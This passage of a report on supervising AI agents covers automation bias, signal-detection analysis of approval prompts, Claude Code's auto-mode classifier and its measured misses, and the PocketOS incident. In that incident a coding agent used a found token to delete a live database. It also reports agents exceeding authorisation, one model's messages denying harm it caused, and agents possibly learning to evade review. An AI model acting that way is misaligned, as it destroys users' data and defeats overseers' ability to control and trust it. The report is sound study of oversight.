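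The percentage is a share of the remaining errors. The 132 cases make up 1.7% of the 8,000 assisted readings, in which the AI also corrected 833 mistakes. The AI may not have caused all 132. In about 0.8% of readings, clinicians who had been wrong on their own gave the right answer after wrong advice, so people evidently change their minds about difficult scans for other reasons too. A fairer measure counts only the readings in which the AI was wrong. By the published proportions, clinicians erred in about 23% of these on their own and in about 33% with the AI. The harm is real but smaller than the headline percentage suggests, and it affected specialists as well as trainees. When Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

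Mammography offers a clearer case of omission. In a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detect) fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking also recorded lower fixation rates, which suggests that at least some readers searched the images less, rather than seeing the cancer and dismissing it.

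A person supervising an agent has to check a finished piece of work, rather than one diagnosis at a time as a radiologist does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this situation by having 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the final checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

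In earlier interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular users, one said they rarely looked through an agent's work unless something had gone wrong. Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some had decided to skip the checks because the task was unimportant, which is reasonable, but others recognised only afterwards that they had lapsed. This poses a difficulty whenever supervisors decide for themselves when to look closely, because a defect with no visible signs gives them no reason to.

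The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. A large "approve" button next to a six-field rejection form would likewise make a supervisor less likely to reject an agent's mistakes.

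Not every experiment finds that people defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert and found no general tendency to prefer the algorithm's. They did find selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it agrees with their stereotypes about the person concerned. A supervisor who does this may look independent because she often overrules the machine, yet still fail to correct its bias against a particular group. People can also rely on automation too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this disuse often results from false alarms, which are hard to avoid when danger is rare.

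### Supervision as signal detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find faint signals in noise, makes the difficulty precise. A supervisor sees a stream of requests, some dangerous and most safe, and stops or approves each one. Three numbers describe the situation:

- the hit rate H is the share of dangerous requests that the supervisor stops;
- the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe requests that the supervisor stops;
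- the base rate p is the share of all requests that are dangerous.

The share of stops that are justified is then pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). When p is very small, most stopped requests are safe, even if the false-alarm rate is low.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful supervisor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A lenient one has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A third approves everything.

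| Supervisor | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, approved | Safe, stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 1 | 99 | 900 |
| Lenient | 6 | 4 | 10 | 986 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 |

A supervisor who approves every request without reading it makes the most correct decisions. A careful supervisor stops 108 requests, but only about one in twelve of those stops is justified, so the supervisor looks obstructive to colleagues waiting for the work. Reviewing every request also takes more than eight hours, at 30 seconds each.

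The careful and the lenient supervisor are about equally good at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. The usual measure of this ability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is about 2.6 for both, where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. They differ in how much suspicion they need before they stop a request. Which threshold is better depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs $2 and a missed danger costs $1,000, the careful supervisor's mistakes cost $1,198, the lenient one's $4,020, and those of the third, who approves everything, $10,000. If a missed danger costs only $20, the totals are $218, $100 and $200, so approving everything is cheaper than careful review even without counting pay for the eight hours of review.

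A better agent makes the supervisor's work harder. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the careful supervisor still stops about 100 safe ones, and fewer than one stop in 100 is justified. Few people would stay careful under those conditions. Improving the agent still reduces the number of disasters, but the supervisor does less to prevent those that remain.

A fixed rule can raise the base rate of dangerous requests among those that reach a person. Suppose a rule lets routine actions through and sends on 100 requests, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. The careful supervisor would now catch about eight of them and stop about nine safe requests, so nearly half the stops would be justified, and the supervisor would have 900 fewer requests to read. But one dangerous request would pass without anyone seeing it, an error of omission made in advance by whoever wrote the rule.

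Warning supervisors to be suspicious can lower their threshold for flagging a request, so they catch more dangerous requests but also raise more false alarms. Improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, requires better information, more skill or more attention.

### What has worked

Skitka tested three remedies at once on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group was told, as in ordinary instructions, that they could check the aid against the gauges. A second group was told that they must check it, and a third was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Teaching students about the errors reduced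 errors of commission by about a third but had no effect on errors of omission. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either.

Adding a second crew member didn't help either. This is the most surprising result, because a second reviewer is the usual safeguard against one person missing something. However, the second student was also working through 75 multiplication problems, and the first made all the responses, so the experiment did not test a careful system in which two people must each approve an action. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, it could also have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a good reason not to assume that two distracted people are as reliable as one attentive person. Using a language model as the second reviewer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since *Trusting the Tool* examines the same over-reliance in models that audit code with the help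 of automated scanners.

The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this came from a later analysis of differences among the pilots and may only mean that conscientious pilots check more. A company that writes a supervisor's name on every approval is using the kind of imposed accountability that had no significant effect in the experiment.

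There is better evidence for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool*, a review of this research, reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. It suits a diagnosis, which a doctor can make alone, better than an agent's hundredth shell command, because the supervisor has no opinion about the command until the agent asks to run it. In the storage job, an employee could list the folders that must survive before seeing the agent's plan, and software could compare the two. Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an explanation points to the lease in the folder, the administrator can check the file herself. A fluent paragraph on why the folder is obsolete mostly encourages her to agree, because it gives her little to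 check.

Another approach is to withhold AI output when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified the range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that withholding those diagnoses would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by recombining answers from the two rounds they had already run, so no clinician worked under the new rule. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, partly because predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients. An agent can't withhold an action it has to take, but it can return the decision to a person without recommending an answer.

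### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper, dated August, extends Bainbridge's work to agents, whose users are also their supervisors. A user has to do her own work while judging the safety of each step the agent takes. The material she would have to review is long, technical and scattered across plans, tool calls and messages, and it arrives faster than she can read it, so she falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As a user does less of the work herself, she also gets less practice in the skills she needs to catch mistakes.

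They then describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. A tired supervisor approves quickly, especially when the request comes with a confident, readable summary. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next supervisor's review even shallower. An agent might even learn which failures people rarely notice. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer measures approval instead of whether the action was right.

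Some parts of this argument have much stronger evidence than others. Experiments have repeatedly found that people miss more when an automated aid is present, and the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues extends the finding to agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on skill loss and reduced critical thinking among people who use automation heavily. But the claim that supervising agents for months makes a person worse at supervising them is largely an extrapolation. Developers' accounts of boredom and distance from their code support it, as does a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. However, the essay writers weren't supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that a person has become worse at catching an agent's errors. A direct test would have supervisors look for the same planted defects before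 and after many months of supervision, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand. The feedback loop is even more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a trained system.

In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. This shows that adapting is harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but they don't think these will solve the problem, because a tired reader can't make good use of them and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. To those who expect better-aligned models to make supervision unnecessary, they respond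 that training on human preferences relies on the same judgements that may be deteriorating.

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers should add friction at important moments, for example by having the supervisor record her own decision first or by asking what assumption her approval rests on. They should also save her attention by letting the agent act freely within set limits, grouping related changes into one review, and leaving software to check whatever it can. Employers should schedule breaks and rotations, have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and give the supervisor's job to someone who knows the work and gains nothing from approving it. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, so their value for agents is still mostly inferred. Mitchell and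 colleagues mark a few as their own new proposals, including tracking whether a supervisor still asks for more information when the stakes rise and checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as she tires.

Of the remedies, canaries would produce the most useful evidence. A canary is a known error that the employer plants in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches it. An employer usually can't calculate a hit rate from real incidents, because there are too few of them and the missed ones may never be discovered. Planted errors make that calculation possible. They also make dangerous requests less rare, so careful reading catches something more often. Bainbridge rejected a cruder version of the idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. Telling the supervisor soon afterwards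 which errors were planted would meet part of Bainbridge's objection. Even then, canaries would measure the supervisor's attention, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is workplace surveillance, and an employer could later use the scores to judge her performance.

Breaks, rotations and canaries work even when the supervisor doesn't notice that her attention has slipped. Without them, an approval gate depends on how carefully she reads each request, which makes an experiment on the permission prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, directly relevant.

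## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the classifier that replaced them

Claude Code reads a project, edits its files and runs shell commands, usually on the user's own computer. It originally asked for the user's approval before each file write or command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, called this a safe default but acknowledged that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August and has since extended it to every plan.

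Users can still switch modes during a session. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes these main choices:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Research only, until the user approves a written plan |
| Auto | Whatever fixed rules or the second model allow |
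| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

### How people answered the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are routine. If 97 in 100 are safe, a perfect supervisor approves 97. But Anthropic suspected approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests, and users' settings support that suspicion.

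By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" permits nearly everything, because the agent can run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic counted 43% with rules of this kind and another 5% who allowed all shell commands. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The option that turns on bypass mode is called "dangerously skip permissions", so these users had seen a warning.

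Outside researchers have found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to decide. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

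Many programmers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The developers reported their own habits. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap between 70% and 43% remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

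### One dangerous command among many

To measure what the prompts achieved, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, since only the displayed text had changed.

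The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
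| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every permission prompt.

The table also shows that the testers were poor at catching the classifier's mistakes. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses rather than 6. They mostly noticed commands that the classifier would have stopped anyway. The result is little evidence of how attentive reviewers would perform. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would have stopped about 70 of the 116.

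Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed them. Breaks and shorter sessions would leave most of the problem in place.

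### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic was testing its own product while it wanted to change the default. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which favours a classifier built to recognise dangerous commands over a person who knows what a particular project must not lose.

The testers were paid to finish a coding task in a disposable environment, so they had little reason to worry about a deleted database. People guarding their own systems would probably do better, but to match the classifier they would have to refuse dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did. The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is less reliable as a measure of how weak they are.

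Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or one person in seven reads everything. In the second case, an employer could assign the reviewing to the careful readers. The published results also omit how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

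Anthropic supplemented the experiment with data from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, and Anthropic advises people to review the riskiest work by hand, so manual sessions may have contained more opportunities for serious harm.

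The programmer Simon Willison found the main result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he agreed that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's report that, in an outside firm's test, auto mode withstood all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in material it read.

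People do much better in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They had no other work to do, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were overreaches. A programmer reviewing their hundredth shell command has none of these advantages. The overreaching actions were also milder, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so the two catch rates don't measure quite the same ability.

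### What the classifier does

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It allows most read-only actions and file edits in the working folder. A separate model, the classifier, judges most other actions before they run, chiefly shell commands and network access. Anthropic's March engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

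The classifier uses a list of actions to block, including mass deletion and changes to live systems. Anthropic supplies the defaults, and users and administrators can edit them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is available to answer during an unattended run, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

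In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had exceeded what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The later experiment lacks a false-alarm rate like this one, but this figure is for an earlier version of the classifier and the company's own staff.

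In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

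Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It said the classifier was no substitute for careful review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves.

That advice makes sense if the person sees few requests, knows the system and takes the time to read, even though people in one experiment caught 13.6%. High stakes don't guarantee any of these conditions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

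### Independent tests of the classifier

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands, but two have tested the classifier, both on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear.

In one such task, a user asks the agent to cancel old computing jobs, and some of the jobs that fit the description belong to other people. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 128 requests of this kind and examined every action that changed something. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, 115 (81%) ran. More than a third of all the actions examined were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can usually review and undo them later, but here some of the files controlled running systems. The classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching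 actions it did review. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately chose the hardest cases.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November with newer models and two competing products. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. It approved the other 54% of out-of-scope actions, while the checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% of its own agent's and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%.

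Claude Code's classifier can also give different verdicts on the same action, which a fixed rule would not. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions, the classifier missed 10 on one pass and 16 on another.

Most of these errors arose from unstated rules. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change, and where. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. When the three agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

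The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than anything a busy user would write. Even so, the improvement is much larger than any Yang and colleagues got from stronger models or extra context. The best argument for having a person approve actions is that the user can apply limits they haven't stated, which a permission checker can't do.

### Is this still human control?

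The first reason to say yes is that the prompts accomplished little. In the planted-command experiment, about 86% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead even though a person could have stopped them. Auto mode can also track a user's reasons better than the approvals that user clicks through when tired. If someone types "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't send its changes to the project's shared copy, the classifier blocks such actions until the user lifts the restriction. The user can also forbid an action with a fixed rule, require a prompt for it, or return to manual mode.

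Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, says that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users may be replacing advance approval with watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But they may also interrupt more because they give agents harder tasks, and a user who gets a prompt at every step has less need to interrupt.

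In auto mode, however, the user no longer decides whether a particular action happens. The classifier infers what the user would have wanted, and its typical error is to infer consent the user did not give. Most users will also rely on a list of blocked actions that Anthropic wrote and they have never read. A user who starts in auto mode by default and sees one notice about it may not understand the system well enough to answer for what it does, which the tracing condition requires. If so, the reasons shaping the agent's behaviour are largely Anthropic's.

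The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a boundary the user typed there can be lost when the software summarises older messages, just as an instruction to the agent can. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action outright.

Users also have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Customers want this, but it also lets a misunderstanding go further before anyone sees it. Users may not feel that they have lost any control. Yan compared a design that required approval for every action with two that required it less often. Participants reported high control under all three, although they blocked noticeably less overreach under one of them.

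In that weaker design, people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When overreaching actions then triggered prompts, they approved two thirds. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it seems, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the person will probably say yes. Someone who never wants an agent to delete a production database should forbid it rather than rely on a prompt.

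The classifier clearly improves safety for people who were already approving everything, and they lose almost no control because they weren't exercising any. Careful reviewers lose the chance to apply their knowledge of limits that nobody wrote down. They can recover part of that control by stating the scope of each task and forbidding what must never happen. Whether auto mode amounts to human control therefore depends more on whether its user does this than on the classifier, and the default setting doesn't require it.

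### Plans and single actions

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and describes what it intends to do, and it normally makes no edits until the user agrees.

A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because users know what they want done but often don't know what a command will do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give a reviewer the most information, while most prompts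 in real products show a raw command on a single line.

Refusing a plan also accomplishes more than refusing a single command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that permission systems should distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If a user refuses one command, the agent may try another way to do the same thing. In plan mode, a user who rejects the plan stays in the planning conversation and can explain what to change.

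The 39% does not measure how well users spot danger, however, because they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since no work has started. People who use plan mode have often chosen to think about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts people who are thinking about something else. To test whether people catch more danger in plans than in single commands, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and count how many reviewers object.

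An approved plan doesn't bind the agent either. The first option on the approval screen normally starts the work in auto mode, where most file edits inside the project run without review. For the storage job, a plan might read "delete every folder that nobody has opened for two years". The employee could see at once that the exception for legal documents was missing and put it back, but couldn't tell from the plan that the Harbour folder contained a lease.

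## The PocketOS database deletion: who holds the credentials

Approval prompts and plan reviews in a coding tool cover only what the agent does through that tool. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent used a token it had found in a file to send a single request to Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts, which agree on most of how the deletion happened.

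### One request

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave this account in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. To do that, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent attached it to a request that named a volume and the command "volumeDelete". The volume held the production data, which customers were using, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

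Railway's report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the request, that the token was on the user's machine and gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume at once. These are the best-established facts, because Railway could see the request from its own side and some of them reflect badly on the company.

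The evidence for the staging task, the credential error and the rules the agent was working under is Crane's own account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the public account includes no reconstruction or audit of the instructions that reached the agent. Some retellings have also added details. For example, document8n repeated a claim on Railway's forum, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that Cursor had been in plan mode. Crane's post does not say this.

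Why the agent deleted the volume is the least certain part of the incident. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. This is plausible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, and the agent's command named the volume. But the model wrote this "confession" after the deletion, so it is not a record of what produced the request.

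There is good reason to distrust such explanations. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and ran current models on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of these its final message omitted or denied the harm. PocketOS's agent admitted the harm, but a model that writes false denials can presumably write false explanations too.

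### Date, backups and recovery

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. A news article that the database reproduces, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

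The disagreement about backups matters more. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's web dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Both accounts can be true if Crane was describing what a customer could reach and Abdelwahab was describing what Railway could reach. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway's engineers used.

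PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, but it later recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

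Several later sources missed that the database was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a monitoring entry with AI-generated text, still lists "significant data loss", and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stated in August that the backups could not be recovered. The damage was a chaotic weekend and a great deal of manual work, which is bad enough for a small company.

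### Why the request worked

Railway's API carries out any request that the attached token permits, whoever sent it. Deployment scripts such as CI jobs, which put new code into service automatically, use the API in the same way. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have". Nothing in the request showed that a language model had composed it, or that Crane had made the token for managing domains.

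Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. Railway's *Public API* and Railway's guide to authentication for agents describe them as follows:

| Credential | What it reaches | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Until someone deletes it |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Until someone deletes it |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Until someone deletes it |
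| OAuth access token | What the user approved on a consent screen | One hour, though the application may be able to renew it |

The agent had found an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the choice between token types obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything anywhere. A project token actually works in only one environment, but he was right that the tokens customers could create in the dashboard did not distinguish between operations such as changing a domain and deleting a disk. Other customers had run into the same limit. When mariocodesforfun asked on the forum for a read-only token, he was told that tokens inherit their owner's access. Another customer wanted read-only tokens for working with AI agents.

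A restriction on a token works only if every system that receives the token enforces it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Railway in which the attacker stole a credential that Railway had intended only for building customers' software. An internal scheduling system accepted the credential as a trusted client and let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of their secrets. Crane and Railway's engineers had each made a credential for one narrow job, and in both cases the systems that received it allowed much more.

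### Two ways to delete a volume

Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to restore it and received an email with a link to do so. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had tried to delete one of two conflicting volumes through the API and had deleted the wrong one, which held production data. An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the documentation said the deletion was permanent.

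It made some sense for Railway to delay deletions only in the dashboard. The 48-hour delay protected people from accidental clicks, whereas a script runs commands that its author chose in advance, and a delay could interfere with it. An agent uses the API as a script does but chooses its commands as it runs, so it needs the protection that Railway had given only to people. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API, and it now delays deletion of the backups as well.

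### Which safeguards would have helped

According to Crane, PocketOS already had written rules for the agent. One rule the agent quoted back to him forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which did apply.

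A better rule might have helped, but the evidence for relying on one is poor. Wang and colleagues tested the incidents that each model repeated most reliably, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. When they restated the rule in the user's message, harm still occurred in 67% to 80%. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence after each tool output worked better. It cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the rate for other models was as high as 62%. But someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and Crane says PocketOS did not know the domain token could delete a database.

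An approval prompt in Cursor would have prevented the loss if someone had read it and refused. Crane does not say whether one appeared. The request identified the volume only by a string of characters, with nothing to mark it as production, so a careful reader could have mistaken it for a staging volume too. When Wang and colleagues added a confirmation step to some of the incidents they rebuilt, none of the 135 sessions caused harm. But their approver was a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for, and the people in Anthropic's planted-command experiment behaved very differently.

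Even if someone had reviewed every Cursor approval prompt perfectly, they could only have stopped actions taken through Cursor. The same token would have worked from another coding tool, an old script, or the laptop of anyone who had copied the file containing it. Crane asked for the check to be at Railway instead, using a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner.

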